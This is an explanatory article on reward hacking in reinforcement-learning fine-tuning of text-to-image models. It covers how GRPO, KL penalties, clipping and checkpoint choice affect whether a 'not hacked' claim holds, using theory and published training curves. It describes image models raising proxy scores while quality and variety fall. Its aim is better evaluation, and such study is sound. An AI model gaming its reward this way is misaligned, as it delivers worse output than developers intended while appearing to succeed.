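# How checkpoint choice and training length affect claims that a fine-tuned image model was not reward-hacked

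## How image models are fine-tuned with rewards, and what "not hacked" claims

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge, loosely filtered collection of captioned images. A much shorter second stage, post-training, then steers the base model towards the pictures people want. Reinforcement learning has become a standard tool for post-training. The model generates images, an automatic scorer grades them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers in the line of work that began in 2025 with Flow-GRPO (described below).

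Developers want vague things, such as more beautiful images or more expressive lighting, but according to McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, nobody can write that "true reward" in a form a computer can maximize. Developers therefore maximize a proxy, such as how accurately a text-reading program recovers the words on a generated sign, and anything the proxy doesn't measure can change unchecked. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score in ways that make its images worse, less faithful to the prompt or less varied. Many papers report that the score rose a lot with little or no hacking. How far such a report can be trusted depends on which saved copy of the model the researchers measured and how long they had trained it.

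### From noise to image

Most recent image generators use flow matching. Pretraining blends a real image x₀ with random noise x₁ to get x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where t runs from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes a few dozen small steps backwards along the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a common base model in this research, takes 40 steps by default. Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise (the "seed") and the same prompt always yield the same image.

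Deterministic sampling is a problem for reinforcement learning, which works by trying variations and reinforcing the ones that earn high rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The update rule needs the probability of each step the sampler took, and computing that probability for a deterministic step takes a lot of work. Also, with no randomness beyond the seed, the model explores too little. The paper's method adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the step's direction to keep the distribution of partly denoised images at each noise level unchanged. Each step becomes a draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve). The network sets the curve's centre, and the researchers fix its width in advance.

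Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that, because the width is fixed, the network cannot widen its search on a prompt where every attempt fails, but it can learn to produce the same image from many different seeds.

### Scoring images in groups

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, came from language models. For each prompt it generates a group of images (24 in Flow-GRPO), scores them, and compares each score only with the others in its group. The result is the image's advantage:

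advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt asks for a sign with a ten-letter word on it, and four images get 1, 3, 4 and 8 letters wrong. If the reward is the share of correct letters, the images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.255. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The update then raises the probability of the sampling steps that led to the first image, raises it less for the second, and lowers it for the fourth. The third image contributes nothing because its advantage is zero. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The updated model then generates new groups of images, and the cycle repeats.

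The division also amplifies small differences. Scores of 0.609, 0.607, 0.606 and 0.602 give exactly the same four advantages, although the scores barely differ. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) traces reward hacking under learned preference scorers to this amplification, in which tightly bunched scores still produce full-sized updates. According to *CANDOR* (2026), however, Flow-GRPO's implementation departs from the textbook formula. It subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a bunched group inside a varied batch would contribute very little to the update.

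Several successors to Flow-GRPO drop the step-by-step probabilities. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe these methods as applying the ordinary flow-matching loss to the model's own images and weighting each image by its advantage. These methods keep the group comparison and the penalty described next.

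### The KL penalty

The advantage formula does not keep the model near where it started, so most recipes subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and a frozen reference, normally the base model, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets its strength. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. According to *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the penalty is meant to discourage reward hacking and limit the loss of pretrained abilities.

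In a flow model the penalty takes a simple form. At each sampling step both models define Gaussians of the same width, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the centres, and the centres depend on the velocities. Liu, Liu and colleagues' formula for one step is

KL = w(t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖², with w(t) = (Δt/2) · (σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)²

Here v_θ and v_ref are the velocities of the fine-tuned and reference models, Δt is the step length and σ_t sets the amount of added noise. The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two velocities. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, σ_t = 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)), the weight simplifies to roughly 1.6·Δt·(1 − t)/t, which is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The penalty is therefore much larger for a departure from the base model late in sampling, when the sampler is refining detail, than for an equal departure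 at the start, when the layout takes shape. It isn't clear how much this affects the finished images, since an early change carries through every later step.

Passaro and colleagues raise a more basic reservation. The penalty applies to the sampling path from noise to image, while developers care about the final images. For Gaussian steps, a suitably weighted penalty equals the divergence between the two models' whole sampling paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between their images. Keeping the penalty low therefore keeps their images close, but the penalty also counts path changes that leave the images unchanged. In addition, β alone does not determine how far a model has moved after a given number of updates.

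### The usual scores

Three target rewards recur in this literature. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether images made from short prompts, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", have the right objects, number, colours and positions. OCR (optical character recognition) accuracy compares the text a program reads off the image with the text the prompt asked for. It divides the number of character edits needed to make the two match by the length of the requested text, then subtracts the result from 1. PickScore is a model of human taste, trained on people's choices between two images made for the same prompt.

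Even rule-based rewards are less reliable than they sound. Zhang and Liu found that GenEval's official rule accepts images with extra objects, while the reward that Flow-GRPO trains on is highest only when the count is exact. The same SD3.5-M images score 0.64 under the official rule and 0.51 under the strict exact-count rule. The detector also makes mistakes. SD3.5-M draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, the detector labels it a teddy bear, and the image fails.

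Researchers check for damage with held-out metrics, which are scores that training did not optimize. They usually compute these on DrawBench, a broad set of test prompts that has little in common with GenEval's templates. The four held-out scores in the table are the ones used in Flow-GRPO's evaluation. The last column comes from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), which used 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible defects, and measured how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, counting ties as half.

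| Held-out score | What it measures | Clean image preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal, predicted from the features of CLIP, a network that relates images to text | 42% |
| DeQA | Distortion, damaged texture and other low-level flaws | 51% |
| ImageReward | Human preference, covering match to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Overall quality and match to the prompt, rated by a fine-tuned multimodal language model | 65% |

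Guessing would give 50%. A steady Aesthetic Score or DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not started drawing broken objects. The exact percentages may not carry over, because the test set is small and hand-picked, and Hong and colleagues ran their training experiments on Janus-Pro, which is not a flow-matching model.

### Checkpoints and training length

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Training length is the number of updates before the checkpoint that a paper reports, and that number means little without the batch size. The released Flow-GRPO configuration generates 1,152 images per epoch, while Zhang and Liu used 64 on a single graphics processor. Computing hours are no better for comparing training length, because the methods differ so much in speed. In Passaro and colleagues' comparison, one setting of a newer method, RAM,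 reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 57 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

The selection rule determines which checkpoint appears in the paper. It might be the last one, the one with the best score, or the first to reach a threshold. Passaro, Lee and colleagues chose the threshold rule because, they say, reward hacking intensifies during optimization. If they are right, a later checkpoint from the same run could show reward hacking even if the reported one does not.

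### Two ways for images to get worse

Some damage is visible in a single image. Hong and colleagues found that a model trained on a human-preference score drifted towards oversaturated colour, while models trained on prompt-matching scores produced bare, object-centred scenes. All of the models produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. A scorer that rates one image at a time can in principle detect this loss of quality.

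Homogenization is the loss of variety among images generated for one prompt from different seeds. Each image may look fine alone, so the fault is visible only when several are compared. Passaro and colleagues leave ImageReward and PickScore out of their measure of hacking because these scores rate each image in isolation and would miss a model that draws nearly the same picture for every seed. GRPO has the same limitation, since its advantage formula does not reward an image for differing from the others in its group.

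Zhang and Liu go further and argue that some homogenization is inherent to the method. Raising the probability of a winning image bends the flow so that nearby seeds also produce that image instead of the ones they used to produce. They also note that failures are varied, so part of a drop in a diversity score can come from the model failing less often.

### Three meanings of "no hacking"

*GARDO* (2025) formally defines hacking as occurring when a model that maximizes the proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the reference model does. This definition applies to a model with the highest attainable proxy score, but papers report checkpoints, usually from before that point, so "no hacking" can mean quite different things. *Flow-GRPO*, for example, states in its abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", which describes particular runs. It also lists as a contribution that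 the KL constraint "effectively prevents reward hacking", which reads like a property of the method, yet its limitations section concedes occasional hacking on certain prompts.

The narrowest claim is that a particular checkpoint is not reward-hacked. To support it, researchers need the target reward, held-out scores and a measure of variety across seeds, for both that checkpoint and the base model on the same prompts. A table of final results can include all of these. It helps if people also look at the images, since the automatic scorers did poorly on broken objects. The claim can be true even if training with the same method leads to reward hacking soon after that checkpoint. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that early stopping halts training before the collapse but leaves its cause in place.

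A stronger claim is that the run was sound up to this checkpoint. Supporting it requires repeating the same measurements, including variety, at regular intervals, because the final scores can look acceptable even if every measure has been declining. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), for example, reports no evidence of excessive hacking relative to the baselines, but also discloses that PickScore fell modestly late in fine-tuning on GenEval. The researchers could not compare images with the baseline's for those experiments because the original baseline checkpoints no longer existed. A run is hard to audit afterwards if its intermediate checkpoints are gone.

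The strongest claim is that the method avoids reward hacking however long it trains. No finite run can prove this. The best available evidence would be runs that continue well past the point where the target reward levels off, with quality and variety holding steady across several random seeds, rewards and values of β. It would also include a theoretical reason to expect training to settle near the base model. A single long run that shows reward hacking is enough to refute the claim for the settings used. McAllister and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO begins to introduce artifacts when training is extended. They attribute this to noisy updates, in which only a small part serves the reward and the rest pushes the model in random directions, causing drift that accumulates.

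*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also gives a general reason to expect reward hacking late in training. It describes how, in proxy optimization, a high score usually goes along with real quality early on but stops tracking quality once strong optimization reaches outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. A short run may end before that point.

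## What theory predicts about training time and the KL penalty

A simple mathematical model shows how training length and the KL penalty act together. It replaces the neural network with a list of probabilities, one for each possible image, that training can adjust freely. Real fine-tuning differs from this in several ways, but the simplified model can be solved exactly, and the solution shows what a short training run can fail to reveal.

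### Where training would settle

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected target reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. For a given prompt, the best possible distribution of images is

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p_ref(x) is the probability that the base model generates image x, r(x) is the image's target reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each image by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z. This is called an exponential tilt, and both Passaro and colleagues and *GARDO* use it as the optimum for image models.

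If the base model generates two images equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the tilted model generates the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01.

Images with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the base model, so the tilt doesn't reduce the variety among them. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum collapses onto the single highest-scoring image as β approaches zero, assuming that only one image has the top score. That assumption is plausible for a preference scorer such as PickScore, which rarely produces exact ties. On GenEval, many different images can get the top score, and the tilt would keep all of them. If a model trained on GenEval draws nearly the same picture for every seed, the objective alone doesn't explain it.

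### The path towards the optimum

Papers usually report models that are still on their way to the optimum, so the path matters as much as the destination. Suppose that training changes the log probability of every image at the rate

d/dt log p_t(x) = r(x) − β · log(p_t(x)/p_ref(x)) − c(t)

where t is training time and c(t) is the same for all images. Keeping the probabilities at a total of 1 requires c(t) to equal the average of the other two terms. Images that do better than average therefore gain probability and the rest lose it, much as with GRPO's advantage. The β term pulls back images that have become more common than in the base model and lifts images that have become rarer.

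*A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general form of this equation. It shows that this form is the small-step limit of mirror descent, in which each update improves the objective but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the previous model.

To solve the equation, guess that log(p_t/p_ref) equals s(t)·r(x) plus a constant. Substituting this gives ds/dt = 1 − βs, and s starts at 0 because training starts from the base model. The solution is

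p_t(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(s(t)·r(x)), with s(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

Without a penalty, s(t) is t. *An Explicit Expansion of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence along its Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow* (Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian, 2023) proves the equivalent result that the model passes through weighted geometric averages of its starting point and its target. *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* (2023) contains a short direct proof.

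s measures how strongly the model has tilted towards the reward. Runs with and without a penalty pass through the same distributions in the same order, but at different speeds. s keeps growing throughout training without a penalty, but with one it slows down and levels off at 1/β, the optimum above. At β = 0.1, a penalized run at t = 30 has the same distribution as an unpenalized run at t = 9.5, and no penalized run gets past the point that an unpenalized run reaches at t = 10.

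In this model, the KL penalty is a form of early stopping, so neither can reach a better combination of reward and diversity than the other. The Flow-GRPO paper claims that the two differ in practice. The penalty has little effect at first. Early in training s(t) is approximately t − βt²/2, so the penalized run lags by only a fraction βt/2. A run much shorter than 1/β therefore provides very little evidence about what the penalty does.

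### A worked example

A simplified model represents each image as a single number x. The base model draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target reward is −(x − 2)²/2, which is highest at x = 2. After a tilt of strength s, the distribution is still normal, with mean 2s/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s). The variance represents diversity.

The true objective in this illustration is −(x − 1)²/2, so the developers want values near 1, but the reward they wrote down favours 2. The illustration's β and time units do not correspond to the settings or update counts of real runs.

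| Training time | KL penalty | Strength s | Variance | Expected target reward | Expected true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | – | 0 | 1 | −2.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 0.17 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| 5 | β = 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| 30 | none | 30 | 0.032 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 30 | β = 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.095 | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| No limit | none | no limit | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
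| No limit | β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.091 | −0.06 | −0.38 |

Researchers who stopped at t = 5 would see variances of 0.20 with the penalty and 0.17 without it, and might conclude that the penalty hardly matters. By t = 30, the penalized run has three times the variance of the unpenalized run. Researchers who stopped early would also miss how much diversity both runs lose after t = 5. The penalized run's variance will fall by more than half before it settles, and the unpenalized run's variance will fall to zero.

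This is hard to detect from the target reward. Between t = 5 and t = 30, the unpenalized run's variance falls to a fifth of what it was, while its target reward rises by only 0.12, about 5% of the total improvement available. On a training curve, the reward would appear to have levelled off.

### Better than the base model, and still hacked

The true objective starts at −1, rises to a peak of about −0.22 at s = 5/3, and then falls. The unpenalized run passes the peak at about t = 1.7 and the penalized run at about t = 1.8, so every trained row in the table comes from after the peak. All of those rows still score higher than the base model, and even with unlimited unpenalized training the true objective only falls to −0.5. A table comparing only the base and final models would therefore show both the target reward and the true objective increasing. Detecting the decline would require measuring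 the true objective at an intermediate checkpoint.

A stronger KL penalty would have prevented it. At β = 0.6 the tilt levels off exactly at the peak, and at higher values it levels off earlier. But finding that value requires a way to measure the true objective, which developers lack.

The checkpoint with the best held-out score may also have lost much of its variety. At the peak of the true objective, the variance has already fallen to 0.375. Like held-out metrics that rate one image at a time, the true objective does not measure variety. It even improves when the variance shrinks, because fewer draws land far from 1.

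Whether the later part of the run counts as reward hacking depends on whether the model is compared with the base model or with the peak in true reward. By the definition in *GARDO*, which uses the base model, it does not count, because a model that maximizes the proxy puts everything at x = 2 and still scores −0.5, above the base model's −1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also compares with the base model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares with the peak, so hacking begins once the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

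It is better to judge a checkpoint against the peak than against the base model. Past the peak, every further gain in target reward comes with a loss in what the developers wanted. A checkpoint that beats the base model shows that fine-tuning did more good than harm overall, but it could still be reward-hacked.

Not every flawed proxy makes the true objective peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks everything correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. In the Gaussian example, the true objective improves throughout training if the true optimum is above 1.75 and gets worse from the start if the optimum is below −0.25. It rises and then falls only if the optimum is between those values.

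Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for a broad class of one-parameter families including exponential tilts, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as the parameter changes. This would make these curves easy to monitor, but the theorem as stated is too broad. Normal distributions with variance 1 and mean θ, with a true reward of 1 + sin x, meet all the stated conditions, yet the expected true reward is 1 + 0.61·sin θ, which has infinitely many turning points.

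A weaker version holds for exponential tilts. If the average true reward of the base model's images at each target score has at most one turning point as that score increases, then the curve of average true reward over training also has at most one. This condition may not hold for images, so the curve could turn again after a single decline or recovery.

### Early evidence from language models

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true score that they could afford to measure many times. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges, used its verdicts to train proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, and then optimized language models against the proxies. The "gold" score from the large model first rose and then fell as optimization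 went on. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, a and b are fitted constants, and the initial model scores 0.

As in the Gaussian example, this formula gives a range of checkpoints where the model is past its best but still beats the model it started from. The gold score peaks at some distance d and returns to the initial model's level only at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The formula is an empirical fit, so the exact factor matters less than the range being wide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that skip the separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

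When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. They call the penalty's effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping", which is what the idealized path predicts, but warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The idealized path also predicts this, at least early in a run, when the divergence is about s²/2 times the variance of the reward under the base model.

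Their training algorithm limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the model, and this limit seemed to reduce over-optimization more than an explicit KL penalty did. They could not explain why. This observation fits less well with the idea that every run follows the same path, because following that path more slowly would not reduce over-optimization.

### Where real training leaves the ideal path

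The idealized equation changes the probability of each image independently, which a network cannot do because all its images depend on the same weights. Kerimkulov and colleagues prove that if the updates are slightly wrong, training still converges quickly to near the optimum, with a remaining error that depends on how wrong the updates are. They extend this result to log-linear policies, a simple class of parameterized models, but no comparable guarantee covers a large image generator.

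Random errors also weaken the equivalence between the KL penalty and early stopping. If training keeps adding random errors to each image's log probability on top of the intended change, then without a penalty the errors accumulate for as long as training lasts. The penalty continually shrinks them, so their accumulated variance levels off. At the same tilt strength s, a penalized run has less accumulated variance than an unpenalized one, and only about half as much if the penalized run is long. McAllister and colleagues attribute Flow-GRPO's late artifacts to noisy updates. If they are right, the KL penalty could have a benefit that early stopping lacks.

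The penalty is also weaker in practice than the equation suggests. In the equation, the further an image's probability falls below its level in the base model, the more strongly the penalty raises it. In real training, the penalty acts only on images that the current model generates. As Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, once the model stops producing some kind of image, the signal that would bring it back disappears. A real run can therefore lose variety that the ideal one would keep or recover.

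#### A penalty on the sampling path

The tilt formula assumes a penalty on the final images, but flow models apply it to the whole sampling path. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that this leads to a different optimum. The sampler always draws its starting noise from the same distribution, so training cannot make an unpromising seed rarer. It can only change which images follow from that seed. The optimum for noise z and image x becomes

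p*(z, x) = p_ref(z, x) · exp(r(x)/β + V(z))

where V(z) is a correction that keeps the total probability of each seed unchanged. In the extreme case of a sampler that adds no noise along the way, the seed determines the image completely, and training on this objective has no effect at all.

The correction stops mattering if the sampler adds so much noise early on that the final image no longer depends on the seed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless and prove that it restores the exponential tilt. The schedule they recommend requires unlimited noise at the start of sampling. According to *Are we really tilting?* (2026), this is numerically unstable, and practitioners use schedules that are not memoryless. The same paper shows that, for Gaussian distributions, the resulting bias moves the mean less towards high reward than under the true tilt and leaves the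 spread larger. At least in that case, the path penalty is more conservative than the tilt formula implies.

The newer methods that train on the model's own finished images fit the theory less closely. Passaro and colleagues note that these methods compute the penalty on images with fresh noise mixed in and weight the noise levels by rules of thumb, so the penalty is less directly related to the KL divergence between final images.

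#### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the scores, but the idealized equation omits this division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. This is correct in the idealized model when there is no KL penalty, because the division then changes the speed of training but not its path.

With a penalty, dividing the reward by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, also changes where training ends up, because it magnifies the reward term and not the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that the version of GRPO used for language models does not settle at the exponential tilt. Part of the difference comes from how that version estimates the KL divergence and doesn't carry over to flow models, but the effect of the division does. Dividing the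 reward by σ is equivalent to lowering the penalty coefficient from β to βσ. As the images become more alike, their scores converge and σ shrinks, so the penalty weakens when it is most needed.

In the Gaussian example, the spread of the scores shrinks almost in proportion to the variance as the distribution narrows, so the magnified reward term stays larger than the growing penalty. With β = 0.1 the two never balance, and the variance falls towards zero instead of settling at 0.091. Only a β of about 1.09 or more would prevent this collapse.

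Real runs may avoid this if they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Flow-GRPO's implementation does according to *CANDOR*. Differences between prompts then keep the divisor well above zero even when the images for any one prompt are nearly identical, so the penalty can still balance the reward. An implementation that divides by each group's own standard deviation lacks this safeguard. Runs reported with the same β in two papers may therefore have had penalties of very different strength.

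## What training curves show about when hacking appears

Researchers have to score a series of checkpoints with held-out metrics and plot the results beside the target reward to see whether a real run follows the rise and fall in the simplified model. This practice predates GRPO for flow models. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues used it in their 2024 paper *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, which introduced the TDPO method. They trained on one reward model and checked whether scores on others also improved.

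More recent curves confirm that held-out scores can fall while the target reward rises. They are much less clear about when the fall begins.

### Falling quality under a rising reward

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case in *GRPO-Guard*. They trained two base models, SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with the closely related DanceGRPO, then repeated the runs with their own modification, GRPO-Guard. They applied no KL penalty, so their results don't test the Flow-GRPO paper's claim that the penalty prevents hacking. Their "gold score" is the average of three held-out scorers, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and HPSv2 (a model of human preference similar to PickScore), with each score divided by the base model's value.

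| Base model and original method | Target reward | Steps | Target reward, before and after | Gold score after (base = 1) | Gold score with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | OCR | 480 | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
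| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | OCR | 540 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With the original methods, the gold score ended below the base model's in every GenEval and OCR run. Wang and colleagues say only that the decline begins "around the mid-training stage". In their sample images for text rendering, the lettering took up more and more of the picture until the scene around it collapsed. The SD3.5-M model trained on OCR also got worse at drawing the requested objects, with its GenEval score falling from 0.63 to 0.52.

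During the GenEval and OCR runs, the researchers tracked only PickScore as the gold score. With SD3.5-M, it fell from 21.5 to 20.4 in the GenEval run and to 20.8 in the OCR run. The 1.1-point loss on GenEval is substantial because training directly on PickScore gained only 1.6 points, though both drops would be barely visible on a vertical axis starting at zero.

The PickScore run is harder to interpret because its gold score rose by 16% even though the model drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted people's bodies. The gold score alone would show no hacking at any point in the run. The scorers behind it rate each image separately, so finding when the faces began to converge requires repeated diversity measurements, which a later section covers.

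### Why clipping failed to restrain the model

Wang and colleagues trace the decline to the clipping rule that is supposed to limit each update. For every sampling step, the rule uses an importance ratio r, which is the probability of the step under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated the image. The ratio starts at 1 and rises if training has made the step more likely.

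Clipping sets a narrow band for r, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε = 0.0001 in the Flow-GRPO runs. A step from an image with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once r rises above 1 + ε, and a step from an image with a negative advantage stops contributing once r falls below 1 − ε. The model should therefore be equally limited in how far it moves towards good images and away from bad ones.

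In a flow model the limits do not work equally. Both probabilities come from Gaussians of the same width. If d is the distance between their centres, measured in widths, then

log r = −d²/2 + d·z

where z is the random noise drawn at that step, with mean 0 and variance 1. The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so most ratios fall below 1. For noise unrelated to the update, r exceeds 1 about 31% of the time at d = 1 and only about 2% of the time at d = 4. Steps with a positive advantage rarely reach the upper limit, so clipping seldom restrains the pull towards high-scoring images. Steps with a negative advantage reach the lower limit more easily.

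Wang and colleagues describe this as an average ratio below 1, but a true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over the older model's own samples, because a few large values balance the many small ones. The formula implies only that the median ratio is below 1 and the average of log r is below 0. The average ratio can still fall below 1 if the software averages log r over an image's many dimensions before converting it back to a ratio.

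The clipping records support the diagnosis. In the Flow-GRPO run, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, and nearly all the clipping at the lower limit happened at the last sampling step. Update size also varied about twentyfold between sampling steps and was largest at low noise.

GRPO-Guard adds d²/2 back to log r and rescales the result so that one clipping band suits every noise level. It also evens out the updates, cutting the twentyfold variation to about 2.5-fold. The researchers tested these changes one at a time in 480-step OCR runs. Correcting the shift alone clearly slowed the fall in the gold score. Rescaling slowed the fall further, but learning was also slightly slower. A weighting from another method, TempFlow-GRPO, made the target reward rise faster, but the gold score began to fall much earlier.

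These experiments are good evidence that faulty clipping makes hacking worse, but they don't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that it is the root cause. SD3.5-M trained on GenEval with GRPO-Guard still finished at 89% of the base model's gold score, and the researchers concede that better clipping cannot remove hacking that comes from flaws in the reward. They also ran GRPO-Guard on SD3.5-M at a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate. GRPO-Guard changes the size of the updates, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit in the main results comes from clipping.

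### A rise before the fall

*Flow-DPPO* accepts that the ratios are shifted but argues that recentring them doesn't fix the underlying problem. Each ratio depends on the noise drawn at one step, so one change to the model can be clipped while another of equal size is not. The paper's method, also called Flow-DPPO, calculates the exact KL divergence between the older and current models, which is d²/2. It blocks an update if the divergence is already over a limit and the update appears to push the current model further from the older one.

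The researchers also trained models with several methods using GenEval2, a newer benchmark of the same kind as GenEval, as the target reward. They tracked PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, on a separate set of prompts. On FLUX.2 klein, a base model with 9 billion parameters, these held-out scores rose and then declined under every method tested. This matches the theoretical pattern, although the paper doesn't give the step at which each curve peaks. Two of the scores at the end of training are shown below, where CPS is an alternative sampler that adds less noise.

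| Method | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | KL divergence from base (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 21.15 | 0.267 | 0.24 |
| Flow-DPPO + CPS | 92.6 | 20.79 | 0.272 | 0.68 |

Four of the five trained models finished above the base model on both held-out scores, but the curves show they had scored higher earlier in training.

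GRPO-Guard did worst here, despite its purpose. But *Flow-DPPO* used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every base model, while Wang and colleagues ran GRPO-Guard at 0.0001 on SD3.5-M and 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev. *Flow-DPPO* also used a clipping band twice as wide as the one Wang and colleagues chose for GenEval. The poor result may be due more to these settings than to the method.

Flow-DPPO does not score higher in every case either. On FLUX.1-dev, it finished with a PickScore of 21.60 and an HPSv2 score of 0.300, below both the base model (21.91 and 0.304) and Flow-GRPO (21.85 and 0.311).

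The five columns in the paper's full table of KL divergences are separate runs, each measured at the end of training. The rising values in the Flow-GRPO row (0.77, 0.79, 1.36, 2.34, 3.81) are easy to misread as one model drifting further from the base as training continues. The first three values are for FLUX.2 with one reward, with several rewards, and with one reward plus classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The last two are for SD3.5-M with one reward and with several.

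The table shows that, among methods that share a sampler, the model with the smaller divergence had the higher PickScore on the separate prompts in all four settings for which the paper gives both numbers. PickScore was also one of the training rewards in two of those settings, so it was a held-out metric only in the other two.

Two details in a figure caption show that conclusions can depend on when a run stops. In the single-reward FLUX.2 setting, Flow-DPPO with CPS ended with a larger divergence than Flow-CPS, but only from about epoch 500 onwards, so a comparison that ended at epoch 400 would have missed it. According to the same caption, the Flow-CPS run on FLUX.2 with several rewards collapsed at epoch 480. The main results list that run with a PickScore of 22.85, the best of the four rival methods, and show no sign of the collapse.

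### A curve that stops before the collapse

Hong and colleagues give the most instructive example of a shortened curve. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards. These included HPS, a human-preference score, and two measures of how well the image matched the prompt: GDino, which uses an object detector, and ORM, which uses a fine-tuned multimodal language model.

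Models trained on GDino or ORM improved steadily on their own reward while HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA declined. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the prompt-matching scores. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

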